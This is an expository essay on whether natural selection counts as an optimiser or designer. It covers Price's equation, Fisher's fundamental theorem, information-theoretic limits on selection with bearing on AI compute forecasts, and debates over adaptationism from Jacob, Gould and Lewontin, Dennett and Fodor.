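George Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced an equation for how selection changes a population from one generation to the next. Biologists now usually write it in a form that also covers imperfect inheritance:

Δ*p̄* = [Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* × Δ*p*)] / *w̄*

Here *p* is any measurable trait, *w* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and a bar means the population average. The covariance Cov(*w*, *p*) is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term averages the differences between parents and their offspring, and is zero when inheritance is perfect.

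Suppose two hares have thick fur (*p* = 1) and raise three young each, while two have thin fur (*p* = 0) and raise one each. The average number of young is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the share of thick-furred hares should rise by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The share does rise by that amount, from two hares in four to six in eight. If one of those six had been born with thin fur, the inheritance term would have halved the gain.

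The equation holds for any trait, whatever the reason some individuals left more offspring. If lightning had happened to kill the thin-furred hares, the covariance would also have been positive. So the equation cannot show by itself that selection improves anything, but it makes it easy to see where a famous claim of that kind comes from.

### What Fisher's theorem leaves out

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that moment. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

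If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which is 1 for the four hares. Dividing this by their mean fitness of 2 gives a predicted rise of 0.5. If the young do as well as their parents did, six will raise three young each and two will raise one each, an average of 2.5, which matches the prediction. Since a variance cannot be negative, it looks as though mean fitness can never fall.

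Mean fitness can fall, and by the 1960s many geneticists had concluded that Fisher's theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that the theorem is true in general and that these geneticists had misread it, because Fisher was describing only one part of the change in mean fitness.

Price gives each gene variant a frequency *Q* and an average effect on fitness *b*. Mean fitness is then the sum of *b* × *Q* over all the variants. With a dash for values a moment later, the total change splits in two:

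Σ*b*′*Q*′ − Σ*bQ* = Σ*b*(*Q*′ − *Q*) + Σ(*b*′ − *b*)*Q*′

The term Σ*b*(*Q*′ − *Q*) is the change that would have occurred if the frequencies had shifted but every variant had kept its old effect. Fisher attributed this part to natural selection, and it always equals the additive genetic variance, the variation in fitness that one can predict by adding up the average effects of individual genes. The remaining term covers changes in the effects themselves. Fisher attributed these to the environment, in which he included climate, crowding, other species and the other genes in the population.

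On this reading, selection always makes a population fitter for the conditions of a moment ago, which have since changed. Price concluded that mean fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase." Fisher had not expected a steady rise either. He measured fitness as a growth rate, and a species whose average growth rate stays far from zero soon dies out or overruns the planet.

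Price thought the theorem correct but less important than Fisher had believed, and he wanted one that measured fitness by a fixed standard. Most mathematical population geneticists still agree with Price, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which argues against their view. Grafen also defends Fisher in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, arguing that Fisher had a simple and robust intuition but explained it badly.

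### Selection making things worse

A small example shows how far mean fitness can fall. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects, as its parent did. Two cooperators get 3 units of fitness each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If 90% of the animals cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average and a defector scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. Defectors therefore spread, and mean fitness falls from 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89 to 1.

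| Share of cooperators | A cooperator's fitness | A defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.00 |

*The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) gives a version of Price's split that applies directly to this case. Baez assumes that each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness. At 90% cooperators, the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)², or about 0.32, which is the part Fisher would credit to selection. But as defectors spread, both types meet fewer cooperators and their scores drop, which contributes about −0.53 to the rate of change in mean fitness. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of about 0.21.

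It seems odd to attribute the −0.53 to the environment, because the only change in this population is that defectors have replaced cooperators. Birch makes this objection to Fisher's split. Selection changes the gene frequencies, and the frequencies change the effects of the genes, so the term that Fisher set aside is partly a result of selection.

### Moran's two genes

One might hope that the trouble comes only from animals whose fitness depends on the company they keep. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that it doesn't. He took the standard model of two genes at different places on the genome and gave each combination a fixed fitness. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists his three results:

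- the frequencies of the gene variants do not by themselves determine mean fitness;
- a population does not, in general, come to rest where mean fitness is at a peak or other stationary value;
- mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

A simpler case than Moran's shows why. Imagine organisms with one copy of each gene, where half carry variants A and B and half carry a and b. Organisms with a matched set (AB or ab) have two surviving young, and those with a mismatched set (Ab or aB) have one. Every set is matched at the start, so mean fitness is 2. If the organisms mate at random, half of all pairs combine the two types, and if the genes shuffle freely, half of those pairs' young are mismatched. A quarter of the new generation then has a fitness of 1, so the mean drops to 1.75, even though the frequencies of A, a, B and b have not changed.

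When fitness depends on a single gene, mating is random and differences in survival are fixed, mean fitness rises reliably and stable populations are at peaks of mean fitness. Birch's survey of later work suggests that little of this holds when many genes affect fitness, or when a type's fitness depends on how common it is.

A population can improve steadily in some respect even when its mean fitness doesn't rise steadily. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied a class of symmetric models in which selection favours an intermediate value of some trait. The average trait moves steadily to that value, although mean fitness goes up and down on the way.

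In some models, mean fitness is the quantity being optimised. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, set out to identify the cases in which a population's dynamics amount to a search for a local maximum. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) also lets the payoffs between types evolve, within limits and slowly compared with changes in the types' numbers. The problem then reduces to maximising mean fitness, which rises in all four systems studied. In the example with the defectors, the payoffs were fixed, so cooperation could not become advantageous.

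### Formal Darwinism

When ecologists say that selection maximises fitness, they usually mean that each animal behaves as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness, given what the others do, not that the population's average fitness is maximised. Every animal in the population of defectors meets this condition, because switching to cooperation would lower its score from 1 to 0. The population's mean fitness is nevertheless at its lowest possible value.

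Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism is an attempt to put this way of thinking on a mathematical footing. He describes natural selection with the Price equation, describes the animal's problem with the mathematics economists use for rational choice, and proves four links between them. As Birch sets them out:

1. If every individual has the best feasible phenotype (its body and behaviour), there are no fitness differences for selection to act on, and no feasible newcomer that selection would favour.
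2. If all individuals fall short by the same amount, there are still no differences to act on, but selection would favour some feasible newcomer.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness.
4. If there are no differences to act on and no newcomer that selection would favour, every individual has the best feasible phenotype.

Grafen originally assumed that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, that all individuals face the same problem and that one animal's fitness does not depend on what others do. He later extended the links to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which also counts an animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Supporters think this kind of result vindicates their view. For example, *The purpose of adaptation* treats Fisher's theorem as a formal foundation for the view that selection leads organisms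 to appear as if their purpose were to maximise fitness, even if they do it imperfectly.

Birch accepts the proofs but doubts they show that populations settle where individuals are fittest, which is what ecologists need. He imagines a population in which everyone carries one copy of A and one of B, the fittest combination available. Grafen's conditions hold because everyone is equally fit and no fitter combination could be introduced. Yet after one round of random mating, a quarter of the offspring are AA, a quarter are BB, and only half are as fit as their parents.

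One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Where malaria is common, the gene settles at a stable frequency that leaves many people with either no protection or the anaemia.

A mutation might eventually provide the protection without the anaemia. In Peter Hammerstein's more general "streetcar theory", a population may make several temporary stops that depend on its genetics, but new mutations keep it moving until it reaches a final stop where each individual is doing its best. This seems reasonable for a trait that faces the same pressures for a very long time, although theory alone can't establish which traits those are. Birch therefore suggests that when biologists find a trait that is close to the best available, they can infer that the unusual conditions for optimisation probably held in its past.

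This is enough to explain how human brains came about, but a forecaster who wants to rerun evolution also needs to know that those conditions would hold again, and neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's links can guarantee that.

### No written goal, and a moving one

Another doubt concerns the word "optimiser". *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an influential AI safety paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimiser as a system that searches for options scoring high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Natural selection has no explicitly represented objective, since no molecule or place in the environment stores a definition of fitness. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless count evolution as an optimiser, which suggests that their definition is too narrow.

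Ordinary software is also evidence that a process can optimise without representing its objective. To find 1/√*x*, a program can start with a guess *y* and repeatedly replace it with *y* × (1.5 − *xy*²/2). With *x* = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, it gets 0.472, then 0.498, and closes in on 0.5. The program contains no error score and no statement of the target, but it would be strange to deny that it optimises. Requiring a represented objective does prevent a real mistake, since anyone can invent an objective afterwards that a rock maximises by lying where it is. But a weaker requirement is enough to prevent it, namely that someone can work out the objective from the mechanism without first seeing where the process ends up.

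A more serious problem, and not just a verbal one, is that what selection favours can keep changing. Male side-blotched lizards come in three throat colours with different mating strategies. Each does well against one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the most common colour changes in a cycle. If such a population returns to exactly its earlier mix, any measure of the population also returns to its earlier value, so it cannot have risen at every step. In that case, selection is not optimising anything at the level of the population.

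Engineers use moving targets too. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, faced a stronger opponent each time it improved. Its training could in principle have cycled without improving, but it produced superhuman play. The computer scientist Ken Stanley describes another example in the workshop report *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a simulation in which mazes evolved alongside programs that solved them. A solver could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one solver had got through it. Stanley also capped how many solvers could reproduce by solving the same maze, so they could not all rely on the easiest one. Both mazes and solvers kept becoming more complex and varied.

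So a moving target can drive improvement or send a population in circles, and we can't tell which from the movement alone. AlphaZero had the advantage of fixed rules for winning. In *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of his book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha concludes that populations climb towards higher fitness only under particular conditions, and even then not usually by the steepest route. He finds in Fisher's theorem only a weak sense in which selection optimises, and thinks it misleading to liken selection to choosing with a goal in mind.

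Natural selection optimises in the weak sense that, at each moment, it favours the variants that reproduce better under current conditions. Whether these short-term effects accumulate over a million years depends on the genes and the environment.

### Selection as learning

Some theorists have treated evolution as a kind of learning to study when small improvements add up. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant models a genome as a rule for responding to conditions, such as which proteins a cell should make when it is hot or short of nutrients. He assumes that there is an ideal rule, and that selection acts only on how well each variant does overall, without any signal about which response was wrong. In this model, a population of feasible size can get close to some simple kinds of rule in a feasible number of generations. It cannot do so for others, including any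 rule that depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, because a nearly correct version performs no better than random guessing.

Valiant's model shows that selection can optimise some things efficiently, but the model assumes the target. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry focus more on how lineages come to vary in useful ways. They argue that past selection shapes how genes interact during development, and therefore what later mutations tend to produce. If limbs have often needed to change length together, a lineage may evolve a genetic system in which one mutation lengthens them all. This process requires no foresight and resembles a neural network generalising from its training data. Like the network, it helps only if new problems resemble old ones.

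Natural selection also changes the frequency of a trait by the same formula that updates a belief on new evidence, with fitness in place of the strength of the evidence. In the hare example, the share of thick-furred hares went from 50% to 75% because they raised three times as many young. Someone who gave a hypothesis a 50% chance, and then saw evidence three times as likely if it was true as if it was false, would also move to 75%.

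Baez uses this connection to replace Fisher's theorem. He uses a standard distance from information theory to measure how fast the mix of types is changing, and proves that the square of this speed always equals the variance in fitness. His version doesn't need to separate selection from environment. But as he points out, it guarantees change, not progress. The cooperators and defectors satisfy it exactly, yet as defectors grow from 10% of the population to all of it, the population gains log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits of information, and loses two thirds of its mean fitness.

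### How many bits?

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Bits can measure how much selection has done, whether or not fitness rose.

In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay calculated limits on how fast natural selection can add information to a genome. In his model, a genome has *G* sites that are each good or bad, fitness is the number of good ones, and the fitter half of the young survive. Without sex, a population can gain only about one bit per generation, because choosing half of the candidates provides about one bit. With sex, the limit is of the order of √*G* bits, because reshuffling the genes keeps producing young that differ by about √*G* good sites, and keeping the fitter half raises the average number of good sites by a similar amount. For a genome of three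 billion sites, that is roughly 55,000 bits per generation.

These rates are for a favourable case in which every site contributes separately. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general bound on the information gained per generation, for finite populations with random mutation. They also count the information that selection preserves against erosion by mutation. Both gaining and keeping a bit require the least variation in fitness when selection on each site is weak, as in traits that depend on many genes of small effect.

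The total information that selection has accumulated is harder to estimate. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, start with a simple estimate for humans. The genome takes about 700 megabytes to write down, and selection acts against changes in at least 7% of it. That makes 49 megabytes, or about 4 × 10^8 bits, enough for the text of some 80 books.

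They then show why this method can go badly wrong. Suppose the effect of each site depends on all the others, and evolution starts from a random genome of five million sites. On average, the population gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any single further change would reduce fitness. Selection now acts against changes at every site, so the method attributes ten million bits to selection. But selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the genome is as random as it was at the start.

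Peck and Waxman instead propose measuring how much taking natural selection into account reduces uncertainty about an organism, given how well each possible type would reproduce in that environment. Someone who knows a place is dry can expect plants like cacti there, and someone who sees a cactus can guess that the place is dry. Real genes interact far more than in MacKay's model and presumably less than in this extreme one, so the figure of 49 megabytes is only a rough guide.

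### Bits against FLOP

Even a generous count of bits is tiny beside 10^41 FLOP. If every site in the human genome stored information from selection, the genome would hold about 6 × 10^9 bits. That total is not implausible at MacKay's rates. Cotra's 10^16 seconds is some 300 million years, and at one generation a year an asexual population could gain 3 × 10^8 bits in that time. For a sexually reproducing population, the limit is thousands of times more than the genome could store.

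The FLOP figure measures the computation used to run the candidates, whatever happens to the results. Suppose the same worms had lived for the same time, but a lottery had decided which of them reproduced. Their neurons could have performed the same 10^41 FLOP, but selection would have contributed no bits. If "optimisation power" is to mean how strongly a process steers outcomes away from what chance would produce, it should refer to the bits. In their argument from evolutionary algorithms, Shulman and Bostrom write of matching the cumulative optimisation of natural selection, but they estimate the computation needed to simulate neurons.

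The bits include everything that selection has shaped, from the liver to the immune system, so they don't measure intelligence either. As the defectors show, a population can also gain bits while its members do worse. Cotra's genome anchor uses a number of this kind, but only to set the size of the model.

Dividing 10^41 FLOP by the capacity of the human genome gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit, and dividing by Peck and Waxman's simple estimate gives about 3 × 10^32. Both figures reflect a process that can test an animal only by letting it live, and both include the computation of every nematode whose lineage did not lead to anything like a human brain. A forecaster who uses 10^41 FLOP as the compute needed to train an AI assumes that engineers will need as many bits as evolution did and as much compute per bit, or that a decrease in one will be offset by an increase in the other.

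## Is natural selection a designer?

Natural selection can optimise in a weak sense without designing anything. None of the biologists and philosophers discussed here thinks natural selection has a designer's foresight or represents a goal. They disagree about the artefact analogy, the practice of studying organisms as if somebody had designed them. A biologist who uses the analogy asks what problem an organ solves and how well, as one might ask about a tin opener.

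In 1802 the clergyman William Paley argued that anyone who found a watch on a heath would infer that it had a maker, and that we should infer the same about living things. Darwin later explained eyes and wings without a maker, and people have argued since then about how much of Paley's description still makes sense.

### Design without a designer

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins counts an organ as well designed if "an intelligent and knowledgeable engineer" could have given it the same features to serve a sensible purpose (quoted in Yampolskiy's *On the Origin of Samples*, 2016). An organ can pass this test even though no engineer was involved.

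Dawkins explains such organs by cumulative selection, in which each round of selection starts from the survivors of the last. He illustrated it with a program that bred a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", out of random letters. The line has 28 characters, each a letter or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40, far too many to find the line by typing at random. Dawkins's program copied a string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy most like the target, and repeated. Its first run reached the target in 43 generations.

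Dawkins warned that the program is misleading in one respect, because it compares every copy with a finished sentence. Natural selection has no distant target. A fish with slightly better eyesight leaves more offspring because it sees better now, regardless of how its descendants' eyes evolve.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the argument more general in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), where he calls natural selection an algorithm. He means a procedure that works the same way in any material, has steps too simple to need intelligence, and always gives its result if the steps are carried out. One of his examples is a knockout tournament. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers drop out, after ten rounds one person is certain to have won ten tosses in a row, although nobody knows how to win a coin toss. A tennis tournament uses the same procedure but tends to find a good player,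 because skill affects who wins. Natural selection is like the tennis tournament when heritable differences affect who survives and reproduces.

The coin-tossing tournament is guaranteed to have a winner, but nobody can say in advance who it will be. Dennett accepts that, in the same way, evolution may be an algorithm that produced humans without being an algorithm *for* producing them. Natural selection also doesn't guarantee a fitter population, as the spread of defectors showed.

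Dennett concludes from this that biologists are entitled to reverse-engineer organisms. A company copying a rival's product takes it apart, assumes that each component is there for a reason, and tries to work out the reason. Dennett thinks biologists should start from the same assumption, because selection tends to remove parts that burden an organism and do nothing for it. He accepts that the assumption will sometimes be false.

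### Jacob's tinkerer

The molecular biologist François Jacob, in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977), rejects the comparison of natural selection to an engineer for three reasons. An engineer works to a plan and foresees the product. An engineer has materials and machines made for the job. A good engineer's products come close to the best that the technology of the time allows, while living things are full of imperfections. Jacob suggests comparing selection to a tinkerer, who does not know exactly what he will make and uses whatever is lying around, such as a broken chair that becomes the cabinet of a radio.

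The lung is one of Jacob's examples. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, and began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger gullet surface did better, so pouches formed there and evolved into lungs. He finds the same pattern in molecules. The chance that a random string of amino acids will make a working protein is practically zero, so new proteins mostly come from old ones. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can keep its original function while the other accumulates mutations and occasionally becomes useful for something else.

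The lungs and proteins are better evidence than Jacob's comparison of the human brain to a horse cart with a jet engine added. He described the brain as a new cortex on top of older emotional centres, a picture he took from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. Researchers who compare brains have largely abandoned that picture, because other vertebrates turned out to have counterparts of the supposedly new parts.

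Jacob's engineer is also rather idealised, since real engineers reuse old material all the time. Yampolskiy points out that successive versions of Windows share code, and aeroplanes have ashtrays because removing an outdated feature can be expensive. But an engineer can also spend five years on a prototype that does not work yet, or throw it away and start again. A lineage of animals can do neither, because each member has to survive and reproduce with the body it has.

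Jacob writes that selection does more than weed out harmful mutations. Over millions of generations, he says, it combines mutations into coherent patterns, gives change a direction, and produces new organs. In his account, selection is a tinkerer that can build an eye, but only from parts already at hand.

### Spandrels

Two years later, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked the way biologists explain individual traits. Their example is the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space that Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. The four spandrels are a by-product of the arches, and artists used each one for a mosaic of an evangelist. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might wrongly suppose the architect put the arches there to make room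 for them.

Gould and Lewontin think biologists often make the visitor's mistake. They call this habit the adaptationist programme and describe it in two steps. First, the biologist splits an organism into separate traits and explains each one as the best design for some function. Second, if a trait looks badly designed, the biologist calls it a compromise with the needs of other traits. The first step can go wrong because some "traits" are not distinct things. The human chin, for instance, results from two regions of the jaw growing at different rates, so it may have no function.

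Gould and Lewontin's more serious complaint is that when one adaptive explanation fails, it is too easy to find another. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy, and to some extent their own mates, less each time. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while another male could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggest that the males had learnt that the dummy was a dummy, which Barash could have tested by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When another team tried a similar experiment on a related species, the males showed no aggression towards their mates. The team then proposed that mates are harder to replace in that species, which would make both results adaptive.

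Gould and Lewontin list several alternatives to adaptation, including chance. If a new mutation gives its bearers an advantage of *s*, its probability of spreading through the population is only about 2*s*. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore has a 2% chance and would have to arise about fifty times on average before it spread, whereas an engineer who found a 1% improvement would be unlikely to lose it so often.

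Selection can also spread a trait that does not improve anything. Suppose a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, but there is only enough food to raise the same number of young as before. The mutation spreads because animals that carry it have more young competing for the food, but the extra young starve and the population is no better off.

Evolutionary outcomes also depend on history. Land snails on windy coasts in the Bahamas nearly always have white, thick, squat shells, for good adaptive reasons. But a shell can develop whiteness in at least two ways, thickness in two and squatness in three, and all twelve combinations exist on the islands. It is probably pointless to ask why one of the twelve is the best design for a particular island.

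By-products can also become useful later. Many molluscs have a zigzag pattern in their shells, often where no other animal could see it, and the pattern probably results from the way shells grow. In one flattened clam, the pattern forms translucent windows in an otherwise opaque shell, and algae live underneath. The windows are useful to the clam, but their usefulness does not explain why so many other molluscs have the pattern.

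Defenders of adaptation replied that the cathedral example proves less than it seems to. *Fodor's Folly* (2007) argues that true spandrels are fairly rare in nature, because selection generally removes burdensome features that do nothing. Dennett pointed out that builders can fill the corner between two arches in several ways, and argued that those at St Mark's chose smooth curved surfaces because they suited mosaics. On his account, the spandrels were at least partly designed. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, adapted the spandrels paper's subtitle to criticise that paper as a "rhetorical programme".

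These replies limit the argument but don't refute it. A by-product that does an organism almost no harm, like a hidden pattern on a shell, can last indefinitely. Gould and Lewontin regard selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and they never claimed that by-products explain most of an organism. They object to biologists who treat a plausible use for a trait as proof of why it evolved.

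### Animals that change the problem

A designer normally has a problem before having a solution. According to *Adaptation* (Lewontin, 1978), biologists think of evolution in the same way, with problems set by the outside world and selection producing better and better solutions. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) argues that these problems do not exist until there are organisms to have them.

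For example, a thrush breaks snail shells on stones, so the stones under a tree are part of its environment. A woodpecker in the same tree has no use for them. Breaking snail shells became a problem only when thrushes evolved into birds that eat snails. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz wrote that a horse's hoof is adapted to the ground of the steppe, but Levins and Lewontin reply that rabbits, kangaroos, snakes and grasshoppers cross the same ground without hooves. A hoof suits an animal of a certain size that runs on four legs, so the "problem" it solves depends on most of the horse's body as well as on the ground.

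Organisms also change their surroundings physically. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, and animals now have to be able to live in it. Levins and Lewontin summarise the standard view in two equations, where *O* is the organism and *E* the environment:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

The organism's rate of change depends on both, but the environment changes according to its own laws. Levins and Lewontin replace the second equation with

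d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

so that each now affects the other. They describe how the sea lion could have evolved from a land carnivore in this way. At first water was only a marginal part of the animal's life. A small change that helped it swim led it to spend more of its energy in the water, which increased the advantage of further changes to its limbs. No stage of this process required an ocean-going animal as the goal.

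This work gave rise to the theory of niche construction, the process by which organisms change the conditions that select them. Odling-Smee, in *Niche construction*, gives nests, burrows, webs and dams as examples. Another example is the earthworm, which, according to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, still produces the large amounts of dilute urine typical of its freshwater ancestors. This ought to dry it out on land, but it survives by working the soil in ways that help it draw in water. Much of the fit between worm and soil therefore comes from changes to the soil.

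In *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, Fromhage and Houston (2022) reply that biologists never believed the equation with *g*(*E*). Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms transform the soil. They also argue that the two equations in the revised pair describe different kinds of change, because only the organism's equation includes natural selection, which accumulates changes that raise their bearers' fitness. Other changes in the environment may help or harm a species, and no process consistently favours the helpful ones.

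They use beavers to make the point. A beaver gains from building a dam only if there isn't one already, so the ability suits streams without dams. If people filled the country with dams, beavers would no longer benefit from building them, and selection would eventually remove the ability if it reduced their fitness at all.

Fromhage and Houston also argue that adaptation can improve steadily even as the problem changes. A predator may benefit from sharp eyes and fast reflexes in both warm and cold periods. Lewontin had compared the usual idea of adaptation to cutting a key for an existing lock. Fromhage and Houston suggest comparing it to a shoe, which changes shape as the foot wears it in.

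Levins and Lewontin are right that nature has no fixed specification for selection to meet, but their conclusion that organisms construct every aspect of their environment is too strong. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes with lenses, which is easy to understand if both faced a similar problem because of how light behaves. Levins and Lewontin admit that such resemblances need another explanation if niches do not exist independently of organisms, but they do not provide one.

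### Fodor's polar bears

The philosopher Jerry Fodor went much further in his 2007 essay "Why Pigs Don't Have Wings" and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), written with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. They accept that species evolved from common ancestors, but deny that natural selection explains why organisms have the traits they do.

One of Fodor's examples is an experiment in which breeders selected silver foxes for tameness and got curly tails as well. It is clear that the breeders selected for tameness, because that is what they had in mind. Natural selection has nothing in mind. Are polar bears white because selection favoured being white, or because it favoured matching the surroundings? In the Arctic the two go together, so any bear that benefits from one benefits from the other. The argument runs roughly as follows:

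1. Some traits always occur together.
2. When they do, every animal that survives with one survives with the other.
3. Only a mind that cares about one of them, or a law of nature that mentions one of them, could settle which was selected for.
4. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws, because what helps an animal depends on everything else about it and its surroundings.
5. So natural selection cannot explain a trait by saying what it was selected for.

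Most replies dispute the third step. In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), the philosopher Simon Blackburn answers that two traits can occur together while only one causes an animal to leave more offspring. Every vertebrate with eyes carries the slight extra weight of the proteins in them, but the advantage comes from sensitivity to light. If it came from the weight, he says, people might have ended up blind, with the proteins stored in their armpits.

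In the same issue, Tim Lewens makes the point with a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. There is selection *for* a property when it causes organisms to survive and reproduce, while selection *of* properties also includes any that accompany the cause. Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls by letting them fall through smaller and smaller holes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of green balls but selection for small ones, even though the toy has no mind.

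Lewens also proposes a test that biologists could run, at least in principle. If they dyed polar bears green and the bears did just as well, that would be evidence that the fur evolved for warmth and that its whiteness was a by-product. The test can't separate the effect of being white from the effect of matching the snow, because dyeing a bear green removes both. Lewens thinks this is harmless, since polar bears are camouflaged *by* being white. Blackburn thinks biologists can separate even these two effects by looking at other animals. Mountain hares change colour with the seasons, so matching the background is what helps across species.

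Fodor could answer that these comparisons need laws too, but people often establish a cause without a law. A doctor can find out that a drug gave a patient a rash by stopping the drug and starting it again, even though it is harmless to most people. If that is enough to establish a cause in medicine, the fourth step does not rule out knowledge of what selection favoured.

However, the argument does show a difference between selection and a designer. A tailor can choose a white coat because it is white, without caring that it matches the snow, even if the coat never leaves the Arctic. Selection cannot separate two properties that make no difference to survival or reproduction, however different they look to us. Selection works through causes rather than intentions, but Blackburn and Lewens need only causes for their arguments.

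### The retina back to front

People who argued for a designer often cited the eye, and their critics have also used it. In the vertebrate retina, the cells that detect light point away from it, so light passes through nerve fibres and other cells before reaching them. The fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot. The octopus eye works in almost the same way, but its detecting cells point towards the light and it has no blind spot.

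Vertebrates and octopuses both evolved an eye with a lens, each from the materials it had. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, while the octopus retina forms from its skin, so their cells start out facing in different directions. For Jacob, this is what one expects from a tinkerer. Gould and Lewontin would treat the direction as an inherited constraint, rather than assume that it must have some advantage.

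Dawkins accepts most of this. In *The Blind Watchmaker* he writes that the retina's wiring would offend any tidy-minded engineer, although he doubts that it harms vision much. He sees no conflict between the excellent lens and the odd wiring, since cumulative selection without foresight can produce both. Reversing the retina would probably take many steps, and if the first step made an animal see worse, selection would remove that change, however good the finished eye would be.

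It has still been productive to ask, as a reverse engineer might, how vertebrates see so well through all that tissue. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues reported that long cells called Müller cells in the guinea pig retina carry light through the nerve layers much like optical fibres. In the human eye, these layers are also pushed aside at the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest. The backward arrangement also has an advantage, because it puts the detecting cells next to a layer that helps renew them and close to a rich blood supply.

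These findings weaken the claim that the vertebrate retina is simply bad, but they don't show that it is the best possible. The Müller cells help solve a problem that the octopus does not have. Dennett's method revealed what the cells do, and the history Jacob describes explains why an eye would need them.

### Three kinds of adaptationism

Part of the difficulty is that "adaptationism" covers several claims. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith separated three of them in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (2001):

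- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that biologists can predict or explain most traits by looking at selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central question in biology, and that selection is the answer to it.
- Methodological adaptationism holds that biologists do best to begin by looking for adaptation and good design.

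A person can accept any one of these without the others. Someone might believe that selection shaped only a small proportion of traits, including the eye and the wing, which most need explaining. This is explanatory adaptationism without the empirical kind, and nothing in Jacob's paper contradicts it. Someone else might doubt that most traits are adaptations but still begin by looking for a function, because a hypothesis about function is often easy to test.

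Gould and Lewontin's snails, shells and lost mutations are evidence against empirical adaptationism, but a few examples on either side cannot settle whether it is true, because that depends on how many traits fit it. Their bluebird story concerns methodological adaptationism. It shows what happens when biologists look only for a function, though the Müller cells show that looking for one can work. Dawkins and Dennett mainly defend explanatory adaptationism, and Dennett also defends the methodological kind. Neither of them needs to claim that every trait is an adaptation. Of the critics discussed here, only Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini offer an argument that would defeat all three kinds of adaptationism, since it would mean that selection cannot explain any trait by what the trait does.

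In *Organisms and Artifacts* (2004), Lewens explains why the artefact analogy works as well as it does. He argues that the words biologists borrow from technology, such as "purpose", "problem" and "design", can make sense without any appeal to intelligent design. Making artefacts also involves selection, since people try out variants, keep what works and copy it. The analogy therefore reflects a real similarity, but it can still mislead a biologist who assumes that every part has a purpose.

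### What the critics deny and what they grant

The table sets out the claims on which the dispute turns.

| Claim | The critics | Dawkins and Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| Selection has foresight | All deny it | Deny it |
| Selection represents a goal | All deny it | Deny it |
| Selection is free to choose its starting point | Jacob and Gould and Lewontin deny it, because evolution modifies inherited bodies | Deny it |
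| The results are optimal | Jacob and Gould and Lewontin deny it | Deny it as a general rule, though Dennett begins by assuming good design |
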